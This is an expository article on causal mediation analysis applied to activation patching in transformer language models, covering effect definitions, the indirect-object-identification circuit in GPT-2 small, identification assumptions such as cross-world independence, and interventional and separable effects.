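# Identification assumptions in causal analyses of neural network activations, and how to relax them

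## How activations are treated as mediators

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before evidence can answer a causal question. For example, comparing treated and untreated patients shows what a drug does only if the two groups do not already differ in something else that affects recovery. Researchers who study neural networks also ask causal questions, such as which internal part of a language model makes it continue a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". They usually replace the values that the part produces and record how the output changes. Explaining the model's behavior from these changes also requires assumptions, which few studies state explicitly.

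This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms a trained network has learned. Its main experiment is activation patching, which runs a network on one prompt while replacing a chosen internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another prompt. Researchers have used it to locate stored facts, analyse gender bias and work out which components cooperate on a task, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) still counts it among the field's central tools. The method is based on mediation analysis, the branch of causal statistics that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. In activation patching, the mediator is an activation or a group of activations inside the network.

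### Activations, heads and the residual stream

An activation is any number or vector that a network computes on the way from input to output. Activations change with the prompt, while the network's weights are fixed after training. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector and then updates these vectors layer by layer. A layer usually has a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. For each token, a head computes attention weights over that token and the ones before it, and researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this literature studies, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

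A head does not hand its output to one particular successor. It adds the output to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The stream at any point is the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Let x be the stream that enters an attention layer and h₁(x), h₂(x), … the outputs of that layer's heads. The stream that leaves the layer is then

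x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

and the MLP adds its own output to that. After the last layer the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary.

If a researcher overwrites one term of the sum, the other terms still reach the later layers, so the prompt can influence the output along paths that avoid any given component. For an attention head, these paths include the other heads in the same layer, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. A study of one head therefore has to separate the prompt's influence through that head from its influence along other paths.

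### Total, direct and indirect effects

The tools for such a division come from research on people. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) considers a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug's total effect therefore includes both its direct effect and its effect through aspirin. An investigator can isolate the direct effect by holding aspirin intake fixed, but cannot isolate the effect through aspirin by holding any variable fixed. Pearl instead imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if treated, so that any change in recovery comes from the aspirin alone.

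Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this scheme to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with a neuron or an attention head in place of the aspirin. Much earlier work had used probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, but a probe can detect information that the network never uses. Vig and colleagues instead changed the input and compared the output probabilities. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5 and 2.4 percent. The ratio of "he" to "she" rose from about 0.14 to 13.1, which is the total effect of changing the word. To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man".

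The general notation needs two prompts, a mediator and an output. Write a for the clean prompt, which shows the behavior under study, and a' for the corrupted prompt, a contrasting one that removes it. M(a) is the value of the mediator on the clean prompt, and Y(a) is the output there. Y(a, M(a')) is the output when the network runs on the clean prompt while the mediator takes its corrupted value. Four differences follow:

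- total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a')
- natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))
- pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')
- pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')

Studies usually average each of these effects over many prompt pairs. NIE and PDE always sum to TE, because the term Y(a, M(a')) cancels. The sum of PIE and PDE can differ from TE, and the difference is the interaction effect, INT = NIE − PIE, which is the part of a mediator's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network.

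Papers use the name "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for different quantities. Pearl's version keeps the treatment at its reference value and changes only the mediator. If the corrupted prompt is the reference, this is the quantity called PIE above. Vig and colleagues followed Pearl. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reserve "NIE" for the version that keeps the clean prompt, because they say researchers run that experiment more often. Their usage applies from here on. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes another pair of names that statisticians use.

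| Quantity | Experiment | Patching papers of 2026 | Pearl | Statisticians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | noising | NIE | NIE of the reverse change, with its sign flipped | total natural indirect effect |
| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | denoising | PIE | NIE | pure natural indirect effect |

### One patch, step by step

The standard worked example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A clean prompt is "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A corrupted prompt replaces the names with three unrelated ones: "When Alice and Bob went out, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence indicates whether Alice or Bob gets the drink. Every name is a single token, so the two prompts line up position by position.

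For both prompts, the output Y is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small across 100,000 clean prompts. A difference of that size means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Noising one head takes three runs of the network:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the head's output at each token.
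2. Run the clean prompt and record the logit difference, Y(a).
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the saved values, let all later layers compute as usual from the altered stream, and record Y(a, M(a')).

The drop from step 2 to step 3 is the head's NIE. Denoising instead saves the head's output on the clean prompt and inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt. The resulting gain in logit difference is the PIE. As an invented example, suppose the clean run gives 3.5 and the corrupted run gives 0. Noising the head lowers the clean result to 2.5, and denoising it raises the corrupted result to 0.6. Then TE is 3.5, NIE is 1.0, PIE is 0.6 and PDE is 2.5.

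Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behavior, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. They also warn that a denoised activation includes the effects of earlier clean activations. A clean value from layer 9 depends on clean values in layers 0 to 8, so patching it in can restore the behavior even though an important component in layer 8 remains corrupted.

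A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt were "When Mary and John went out, Mary gave a drink to", some name would still occur twice, and only the identity and position of the right answer would change. A head whose output encoded only that a name had been repeated would look irrelevant, although the three-name prompt would reveal it. The effect size therefore depends on the pair of prompts as well as on the head.

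The estimated effect also depends on the output measure. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. A component that raises the logits of all names equally does not change it, and it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so components' contributions roughly add. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also mislead. On a corrupted prompt that favors the wrong name, a patch that only damages the network can lower that name's logit, which looks like a recovery.

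### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used patching to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to produce a behavior. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice (the subject, here "John"), and output the one that remains.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
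| Previous-token heads | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | at the second "John", use that copied information to signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | pass the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | at the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
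| Negative name movers | 2 | attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | take over the copying when the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a variant in which the replaced value reaches only chosen later components. They first looked for heads with a strong direct influence on the logits. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference, and they called these heads name movers. As further support for this label, they passed a name through the matrices that determine what a name mover writes and found that name among the top five logits in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They then looked for heads that influence the name movers, and continued in this way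 towards the input.

Setting every head outside the circuit to its average output on three-name prompts preserved 87 percent of the logit difference. This is good evidence that the circuit's 26 heads account for much of the model's performance on the task, but it covers only attention heads, since the MLPs ran normally. Disabling any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them left the model unable to do the task.

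GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and the task is narrow. Researchers still use both because success depends on a single token and the sentences vary along controlled dimensions. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives these reasons for reusing the task. Researchers can also check later methods against the existing description of the circuit.

### Which activations can serve as mediators

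Attention heads are one of several kinds of mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) organizes the field by what kind of mediator a study uses and how it searches among mediators of that kind.

Whole layers are easy to test because there are few of them, but each holds so much information that finding an effect there explains little. Single neurons are more fine-grained, and a researcher can test them all, though according to the survey they often respond to unrelated inputs. Attention heads are useful for studying how information moves between tokens, but they also tend to serve several functions, and other heads may compensate when one is disabled. A direction (a weighted combination of neurons) or a subspace of several dimensions can match a human concept more closely than any single neuron does. However, there are infinitely many of both,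 and finding them usually requires training an extra model whose parameters are not part of the network. Few causal studies have examined non-linear features, such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

The kind of mediator determines how researchers search for it. For a finite list of candidates, Mueller and colleagues describe an exhaustive search that patches each candidate, scores it by its indirect effect and keeps those with the highest scores. For a continuous space of candidates, researchers use optimization, either with labeled data and a hypothesis about the algorithm or without them.

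### Three questions of identifiability

Something is identifiable if the available evidence, together with the stated assumptions, determines it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines an estimand as the exact quantity that would answer a study's question, and an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish. In the study of activations, "identifiable" can refer to an effect, to the variables or to an explanation, and identifying one does not by itself identify the others.

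An effect is identifiable if the evidence determines its size. For patients, the natural indirect effect (NIE) usually isn't identifiable without extra assumptions. As Pearl notes, nobody can learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating that patient. With a network, Vig and colleagues stress, researchers can run the same sentence under any intervention, so once they have chosen two prompts, a mediator and an output, they can compute Y(a, M(a')). They still have to check that the computed number is the intended estimand, because the NIE and PIE are both exact but can differ.

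The variables are identifiable if the evidence determines which internal quantities to treat as units. Behavior alone cannot determine this. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior, so behavior does not single out any set of axes in the stream. Heads avoid this ambiguity because the architecture sets their boundaries, but those boundaries need not match the variables in the algorithm. A researcher can therefore measure a head's NIE precisely even when the head combines several functions.

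An explanation is identifiable if only one account of the computation passes the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this on networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough to enumerate every candidate. Different circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could be interpreted in more than one way. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they found that several algorithms matched the same network under intervention, and that a single algorithm could match it in more than one place.

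## The standard identification assumptions, and which of them a neural network satisfies

Statisticians developed the assumptions of mediation analysis for studies of people, in which each person receives only one treatment. In one such study, JOBS II, researchers invited 1,249 randomly chosen unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. The workshops were meant to reduce depressive symptoms, and in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) ask how much of any reduction comes from finding work. Here a stands for the workshops, a' for the booklet, M for whether a person found work and Y for their symptoms. The natural indirect effect (NIE) depends on Y(a, M(a')), the symptoms of someone who is invited to the workshops but has the job status they would have had with the booklet. No participant's record contains this value, because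 nobody was in both groups.

### What each assumption requires

In the formulas below, A is the treatment a person received, t and t' can each be either treatment, and C is the characteristics measured before treatment. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

Consistency connects the hypothetical values to the recorded ones:

M = M(t) if A = t, and Y = Y(t, m) if A = t and M = m

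If someone received the booklet, the job status in their record is M(a'). The assumption fails when one label covers several treatments, for example if "workshop" meant a good course in one town and a poor one in another. Mediation analysis also assumes composition, Y(t, M(t)) = Y(t), which means that setting the mediator to the value it would have had anyway under t does not change the outcome.

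Positivity concerns which cases can occur. Cheng, Guo and Liu (2022), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders*, write it as two conditions:

0 < P(A = t | C = c) < 1 and 0 < P(M(t) = m | A = t, C = c) < 1

Every kind of person must have some chance of each treatment and, under each treatment, some chance of each mediator value. If no invited person over sixty found work, the data cannot show how invited people over sixty would have felt if they had. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2020) stresses that the exact requirement differs between estimands. For Y(a, M(a')), it is enough that any job status found among people given the booklet also occurs among similar people who were invited.

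Sequential ignorability rules out hidden common causes (confounders). It has two parts, one for the treatment and one for the mediator:

- treatment ignorability: {Y(t', m), M(t)} ⊥ A | C
- mediator ignorability: Y(t', m) ⊥ M(t) | A = t, C

Treatment ignorability means that, among people with the same C, those who got the workshops would have fared no differently from the others without them. Random assignment secures this. Mediator ignorability means that, within a treatment group and among people with the same C, finding work is unrelated to how a person would feel with or without work. Random assignment of the workshops does not secure this, because it does not randomize who finds work. People who were less depressed at the start may both find work more easily and feel better later, so investigators have to measure earlier depression and adjust for it.

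When t and t' are the same treatment, mediator ignorability is a statement about one group of people in one situation. When they differ, it connects two situations that no person is ever in together. Statisticians call this case cross-world independence:

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a') | C

Together, the assumptions let an investigator compute the missing average from ordinary data by what statisticians call the mediation formula:

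mean of Y(a, M(a')) = Σ over c and m of E[Y | a, m, c] · P(m | a', c) · P(c)

Each factor on the right comes from people in a single group. Only cross-world independence justifies multiplying factors from different groups. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, describes this assumption as ruling out hidden confounding between variables in different counterfactual situations, and adds that investigators need it even if they randomize both the treatment and the mediator.

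### The two coins

An artificial version of the drug and aspirin example shows why no trial can test cross-world independence. Here 1 means giving the drug and 0 means withholding it. Without the drug, nobody recovers, and whether a patient takes aspirin, M(0), is a fair coin toss. With the drug, everyone gets a headache and takes aspirin, so M(1) = 1. Half of the treated patients would recover only with aspirin (V = 1) and the other half only without it (V = 0). V is therefore also a fair coin toss, and Y(1, m) = 1 exactly when m = V.

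It follows that Y(1, M(0)) is 1 when the two coins agree and 0 when they differ. Its average depends entirely on how the coins are related:

| V compared with M(0) | Mean of Y(1, M(0)) | NIE | Pure direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| always equal | 1 | −1/2 | 1 |
| independent | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| always opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

If the coins are equal, the drug's influence on aspirin-taking does harm. If they are opposite, it accounts for the drug's entire benefit. In a trial without the drug, half the patients take aspirin and none recover. When patients are given the drug, all take aspirin and half recover. If the investigators give the drug and also assign aspirin, half of those assigned aspirin recover, and so do half of those assigned none. These results are the same whether the coins are equal, opposite or independent, because M(0) can be observed only in untreated patients and V only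 in treated ones. The mediation formula therefore gives 1/2 in all three cases, which is right only if the coins are independent.

### What full access to a network secures

For a neural network, the unit is a pair of prompts instead of a patient. Noising copies M(0) from the corrupted prompt into the clean run, which gives Y(1, M(0)) for that same pair. We can then average over many pairs to find out whether the mean is 1, 1/2 or 0.

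Rerunning works because a deterministic network has no hidden state that changes between runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network as a causal model in which the input is the only source of outside randomness and everything else is a fixed function, so the same prompt is the same "patient" each time. Cross-world independence need not hold. M(a') and Y(a, m) are constants within one pair, so they are trivially independent there. They may be related across pairs, for instance because both depend on the sentence template, but the researcher has measured this relation too.

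| Assumption | Secured in a deterministic network? | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | yes | turn off random components such as dropout; write each value back exactly where it was read |
| Positivity | replaced by control | write in the value instead of waiting for it to occur |
| Treatment ignorability | yes | choose the prompt; the weights are the same for every prompt |
| Mediator ignorability | yes | overwrite the activation, so that nothing earlier determines it |
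| Cross-world independence | not needed | run both prompts of a pair and carry the value across |

To compute the NIE, a researcher has to insert the activation from the same pair. If the activation comes from another pair, chosen at random, the coin example gives 1/2 in all three cases. That average is a different but legitimate estimand, one of several that statisticians have proposed because they avoid cross-world assumptions.

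Composition implies that patching an activation from the clean run into the same clean run should leave the output unchanged, apart from rounding. This gives an easy test of the code, because if the output changes, the patch is probably writing to the wrong place or token. Wang and colleagues inserted an average activation in their knockouts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces this average, so it does not correspond to M(a') for any corrupted prompt, and patching it in defines neither a pure indirect effect (PIE) nor an interaction effect (INT).

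Positivity is the assumption in the table that a neural network satisfies least well. Strictly speaking, a deterministic network violates it completely, because a given prompt always produces the same value of M and every other value has probability 0. Overwriting M makes it possible to compute a number anyway, but does not show that the later layers would ever receive the resulting combination of values in normal use.

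### The recanting witness

Some variables defeat cross-world independence even when investigators measure them. The JOBS II workshops may raise self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own abilities. Call it L, and suppose it both helps people find work and improves their mood directly. Written out in full, the quantity that the NIE requires is

Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a, L(a), M(a', L(a')))

L has to take its workshop value where it acts directly on mood, and its booklet value where it acts through work. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness, a term from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) that compares the variable's different values on the two paths to a witness's changed testimony. Formally, a recanting witness is a variable that the treatment directly affects and that has one path to the outcome that belongs to the effect of interest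 and another that does not.

Adjusting for L removes the part of the indirect effect that runs from the workshops through confidence to work, but not adjusting for it leaves the mediator and the outcome confounded by L. A correct average would require the joint distribution of L(a) and L(a'), but, as with the two coins, an investigator can observe only one of the two values in a given person. More generally, Steen and Vansteelandt report that if there are no hidden variables and the random influences on different variables are independent, data identify the effect along a chosen set of paths exactly when that set has no recanting witness. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids nested quantities such as Y(a, M(a')), and its results remain closely tied to the older approach except where a recanting witness is present.

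In a transformer, the residual stream gives every component a recanting witness. Each head reads the stream x that enters its layer, but x also travels past the head unchanged, so the prompt influences the output both through x and the head and through x alone. The same is true of each MLP. When a researcher noises a head, the head's output reflects the corrupted x while the clean x flows past it. A person would need to have two levels of confidence at once for this to happen, but in a network the two values come from separate runs, so researchers can still compute the effect despite the recanting witness.

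### Identified, but not the effect of one component

Two recent claims about patching can therefore both be true. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the mediation estimand is unique and identifiable once the model and the intervention are fully specified. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the NIE does not isolate what a component contributes by itself. Even when the evidence determines an estimand's value, how to interpret that value is a separate question.

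To see the difference, let h be a component's clean output and r everything that bypasses it, with h' and r' for the corrupted values. Let Φ(r, h) be the network's output. Then

- NIE = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h')
- PIE = Φ(r', h) − Φ(r', h')

Suppose r = h = 1 and r' = h' = 0. If the later layers add r and h, so that Φ = r + h, the NIE and the PIE are both 1. If they multiply r and h, so that Φ = r × h, the NIE is 1 and the PIE is 0. In the multiplying network, the NIE of 1 depends on the clean bypass as much as on the component.

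Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the PIE as the component's own effect, since every path around the component stays at its corrupted value. This is a reasonable convention, but the PIE also depends on the background, meaning the state of the rest of the network. In the multiplying network, the PIE is 0 only because the rest of the network is corrupted, and few people would conclude that the component does nothing. When the later layers do more than add, there may be no single number for a component's own effect, so a study has to report which background it used.

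In the example, the stream can be a recanting witness in both networks, but the NIE and the PIE differ only in the network that multiplies. A bypass makes an interaction possible, and the size of the interaction depends on what the later layers compute.

A component's large effect also does not establish that a mechanism resides there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a mechanism's location is not identifiable, because several parts of a network may each be sufficient for the same behavior.

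### Where confounding returns

The table above applies when the researcher chooses the prompts, overwrites the activation and reruns the same deterministic computation. Many studies of activations omit one of these steps, which can reintroduce confounding.

Probes read activations without overwriting them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who labels prompts by whether the model refuses them and finds that the activations h at some layer predict the label. This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer. It does not identify how changing h would affect refusals, because earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both h and the refusal. Suppose an early layer encodes any mention of weapons, and this information reaches h but affects the output by a separate route. A probe on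 h could then be perfectly accurate even though overwriting h would not change whether the model refuses.

Joshi and colleagues describe two stronger kinds of evidence. The first comes from replacing h. If this changes the rate of refusal, the researcher may conclude that intervening on h affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that h is the refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The second comes from taking one successful jailbreak and asking which change to h would have produced a refusal. The answer holds for that run, and applying it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

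In medicine, researchers usually handle confounding by measuring the common causes and adjusting for them. With recorded activations, full adjustment violates positivity, because the common causes all lie in the prompt and the earlier layers, and holding these fixed leaves h with only one possible value. Adjusting for less leaves some variation in h, but may also leave some confounding. Recordings alone can therefore identify the effect of h only under extra assumptions, such as that a short list of concepts captures every relevant common cause, and overwriting h is usually easier to defend than relying on these assumptions.

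A researcher controls which prompt the network receives, so treatment ignorability holds for the prompt, but it may not hold for the concept the researcher has in mind if a prompt pair changes two concepts at once. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which no analysis can separate if they always change together in the data. The three-name corrupted prompt of the IOI task has a milder version of this problem, because it changes both which names occur and whether a name occurs twice. Adding the prompt "When Alice and Bob went out, Bob gave a drink to" helps separate these changes, because it changes the names but keeps the repetition. A head that responds to the three-name prompt but not to this one is probably responding to whether a name repeats.

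Sometimes no such extra prompt exists. *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models respond to the content of a question or to its wording, with the wording as the mediator. The paper states that positivity, consistency and sequential ignorability all hold in its setting. But hiding the number 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" changes both the content and the wording. Measuring the intended effect would require a question worded as if the number were hidden, with the number still there. The paper uses a question with the word "is" hidden instead, and calls the result an approximation. The accuracy of this approximation depends on whether hiding "is" changes the wording about as much as hiding "50" does, and the three assumptions don't guarantee this.

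The recanting witness problem recurs in generated text, and rerunning the model does not automatically remove this form of it. A language model usually samples each new token from its predicted probabilities and then reads that token as part of its input. Suppose a researcher studies an activation that arises halfway through an answer. The answer's earlier tokens depend on the prompt, and they affect both that activation and the rest of the answer, just as self-efficacy affects both work and mood.

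A fixed random seed makes each run repeatable, but it does not determine how the outputs of the two runs are related. Suppose the first token is "Yes" or "No", each with probability close to one half on both the clean and the corrupted prompt. A sampler that lists the tokens in a fixed order and uses the same random number for both prompts will nearly always pick the same token twice. If the sampler instead lists the more likely token first, and "Yes" is slightly more likely on the clean prompt and "No" on the corrupted one, the same random number will nearly always pick opposite tokens. With a fresh random number for each run, the two tokens are independent. All three procedures produce the same distribution of text for any single prompt.

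This is the two-coin example again. If the later activation records the first token, and the output is 1 when that record matches the token actually in the text, the mean of Y(1, M(0)) is about 1, 0 or 1/2, depending on the sampler. Each value can be computed, but the differences between them come from a programming detail, not from the network's weights.

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity in three ways. They can force the same tokens into both runs, but this discards any part of the effect that passes through the earlier text. They can take the most probable token at every step, which makes generation deterministic, but then they are studying a different behavior from the one users see when the model samples. Or they can draw the two runs independently and average over many draws, but then they should report the result as an effect of randomly drawn mediator values, not as the NIE.

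## Effects that can be identified under weaker assumptions

Statisticians call an effect of randomly drawn mediator values an interventional effect. Estimating this effect is one of several ways to avoid relying on cross-world independence or another standard assumption. Some of these approaches change the question, some give a less precise answer, and the rest replace the assumption with a new one. The statistical papers concern patients, students and survey respondents, so the comparisons with network operations below are based only on the definitions and are not findings of those papers.

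### Drawing the mediator at random

The natural indirect effect (NIE) depends on the mediator value that the same person would have had under a'. An interventional effect instead uses a value drawn from the whole group of similar people. Let G(a') be a random draw from the distribution of M(a') among people with the same measured characteristics C. Then

interventional indirect effect = mean of Y(a, G(a)) − mean of Y(a, G(a'))

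Given C, the draw is unrelated to anything else about the person, so investigators no longer have to assume cross-world independence. They can also allow a confounder L that the treatment affects, such as self-efficacy in the JOBS II study. The identifying formula, which Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, sets out, is

mean of Y(a, G(a')) = Σ over c, l and m of E[Y | a, l, m, c] · P(l | a, c) · P(m | a', c) · P(c)

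Here, self-efficacy follows its distribution under the workshop, while job status follows its distribution under the booklet. The formula does not use the joint distribution of L(a) and L(a'), which we could not learn from any data. It requires L and C together to include every common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

In the coin example, G(0) is a fresh coin toss, independent of V. The mean of Y(1, G(0)) is therefore 1/2 whether the original coins are equal, independent or opposite. G(1) is always 1, so the mean of Y(1, G(1)) is also 1/2, and the interventional indirect effect is 0 in all three worlds. This correctly predicts what would happen if doctors gave aspirin to a random half of the treated patients. However, the NIE differs between the three worlds, and the interventional effect cannot distinguish them.

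Miles argues that a measure of mediation should be zero whenever no individual's outcome changes through the mediator, a requirement called the sharp null criterion. The NIE meets it, but the interventional effect can be nonzero even when the mediator transmits no effect.

An artificial version of JOBS II shows how this happens. Half the participants find work only if they attend the workshops, but their mood is low with or without work. The other half find work either way, and their mood is good only if they have it. Nothing measured beforehand distinguishes the two halves. Work transmits no effect of the workshops to anyone, because work doesn't affect mood in the first half and the workshops don't affect work in the second. Yet everyone has work after the workshops, and only half do after the booklet. If we draw job statuses at random from the booklet distribution, half of the people whose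 mood depends on work would be out of work. The share of all participants in a good mood would fall from 1/2 to 1/4, so the interventional effect is 1/4.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, whom Miles quotes, had expected such cases only in "extremely unusual settings", because they require that no person has both a mediator that responds to the treatment and an outcome that responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling these cases out is a further assumption. Under that assumption, a nonzero interventional effect does show that some mediation occurs, but its sign can still be wrong. If we make the stronger assumption that the treatment and the mediator do not interact on average, the interventional effect equals the NIE, even if L is present. But the NIE is then identifiable too, so the interventional effect no longer has an advantage over it.

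Without such assumptions, the effect compares two policies. Miles illustrates this with HIV patients in Nigeria who received one of two drug regimens. The mediator was how reliably they took their pills, and the outcome was whether the treatment failed to suppress the virus. An earlier analysis estimated the effect at 0.0014, which was not statistically significant. If that estimate were exact, giving patients adherence levels drawn at random from those typical of one regimen instead of the other would raise the risk of failure by 0.14 percentage points. It would not show that adherence mediates the regimen's effect for any patient. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts this criticism and, to overcome it, replaces the random draws with another class of interventions called information transfers.

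The closest network operation is resampling, in which a researcher replaces an activation with its value on another, randomly chosen prompt. The pool of prompts corresponds to the people with the same C. If the pool contains only the corrupted partner of the clean prompt, there is only one value to draw. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models*, note that a random draw equals the individual's own value when the covariates fully determine the mediator. For a single prompt pair in a deterministic network, the interventional effect therefore equals the NIE.

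Miles's objection also applies to networks when activations are resampled from a wider pool of prompts. Suppose that in half the sentence templates, a head's output changes between the clean and the corrupted prompt, but later layers don't use it. In the other half, later layers use the output, but it doesn't change between the two prompts. The NIE is then zero for every pair. Resampling within each template also gives zero, but resampling across all templates can give a nonzero effect, for the same reason as in the JOBS II example. A study that resamples activations should therefore report which prompts were in the pool.

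Wang and colleagues' knockouts inserted an average activation, which is a different operation from inserting a randomly drawn one. If a head outputs −1 or 1 with equal probability and the later layers square this number, every random draw gives 1, while the average activation gives 0.

### Several mediators of unknown order

Investigators often suspect that an effect has several mediators but don't know which ones affect the others. *Disentangling indirect effects through multiple mediators without assuming any causal structure* (Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues, 2021) discusses an experiment on prejudice towards a political outgroup, in which the treatment made people feel politically included. The treatment may have reduced prejudice by making the outgroup's worldview seem less different (M₁) or by making the outgroup seem fairer (M₂). If one of these mediators affects the other, the first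 is a recanting witness for the effect through the second. An analysis of separate paths has to assume a causal order for the two mediators.

Interventional effects avoid this by drawing each mediator separately from its own distribution:

- effect via M₁ = mean of Y(a, G₁(a), G₂(a')) − mean of Y(a, G₁(a'), G₂(a'))
- effect via M₂ = mean of Y(a, G₁(a), G₂(a)) − mean of Y(a, G₁(a), G₂(a'))

The effect via M₁ includes any influence that reaches M₁ through M₂. The two mediators may share hidden causes, provided the covariates account for every common cause of the mediators and the outcome. If the outcome is a simple sum of contributions, the effect via each mediator is the treatment's total effect on that mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome.

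When the mediators interact, the effect attributed to each can depend on how they are labelled. Suppose that Y = M₁ × M₂ and the treatment changes both mediators from 0 to 1. The effect via M₁ is 0, because M₂ is still 0 when M₁ changes, and the effect via M₂ is 1, because M₁ is already 1 by then. Swapping the labels reverses these results. Loh and colleagues (2019) recommend repeating the analysis with the labels in different orders.

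Part of the effect may also not be attributable to any single mediator. Suppose M₁ and M₂ are fair coin tosses, each scored 0 or 1. They are independent without the treatment and always agree with it. If Y = M₁ × M₂, the treatment raises the mean outcome from 1/4 to 1/2. Both separate effects are 0, because the treatment doesn't change either coin's distribution. Loh and colleagues call the 1/4 increase the indirect effect due to the mediators' mutual dependence. In their linear model, it equals the interaction coefficient times the change in the mediators' covariance, which here is 1 × 1/4.

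These effects are useful in a transformer for studying mutual dependence between components. They aren't needed to handle uncertainty about the order of the components, because that order is known within a single run. A researcher can resample two heads together, taking both outputs from the same prompt, or separately, taking them from different prompts. If the results differ, the later layers respond to the relation between the two outputs as well as to each output alone.

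An intervention can change the distribution of outcomes without changing the average. *Distributional Causal Mediation via Conditional Generative Modeling* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies interventional effects to the whole distribution, under the usual assumptions of consistency, positivity and no hidden confounding. It gives the example of a school that groups pupils by ability, which may widen the gap between strong and weak pupils while leaving the class average unchanged. Similarly, a head that raises the logit difference on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the rest would have an average effect of zero.

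### Splitting the treatment into parts

Another approach, suggested by Pearl's drug example, is to change the drug so that it no longer causes headaches. This removes the need to set a patient's aspirin intake to the value it would have had in another situation. Robins and Richardson developed this idea in 2010, and *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* extends it. The resulting quantities are called separable effects.

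The standard illustration is smoking. Let N be the nicotine in a cigarette and O everything else in it. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks (Y) only by causing hypertension (M), and the other components affect heart attacks only in other ways. Then

separable indirect effect = mean of Y(n = 1, o = 1) − mean of Y(n = 0, o = 1)

The second term is the rate of heart attacks among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. It involves no cross-world quantity, and a trial with all four combinations of N and O could measure it.

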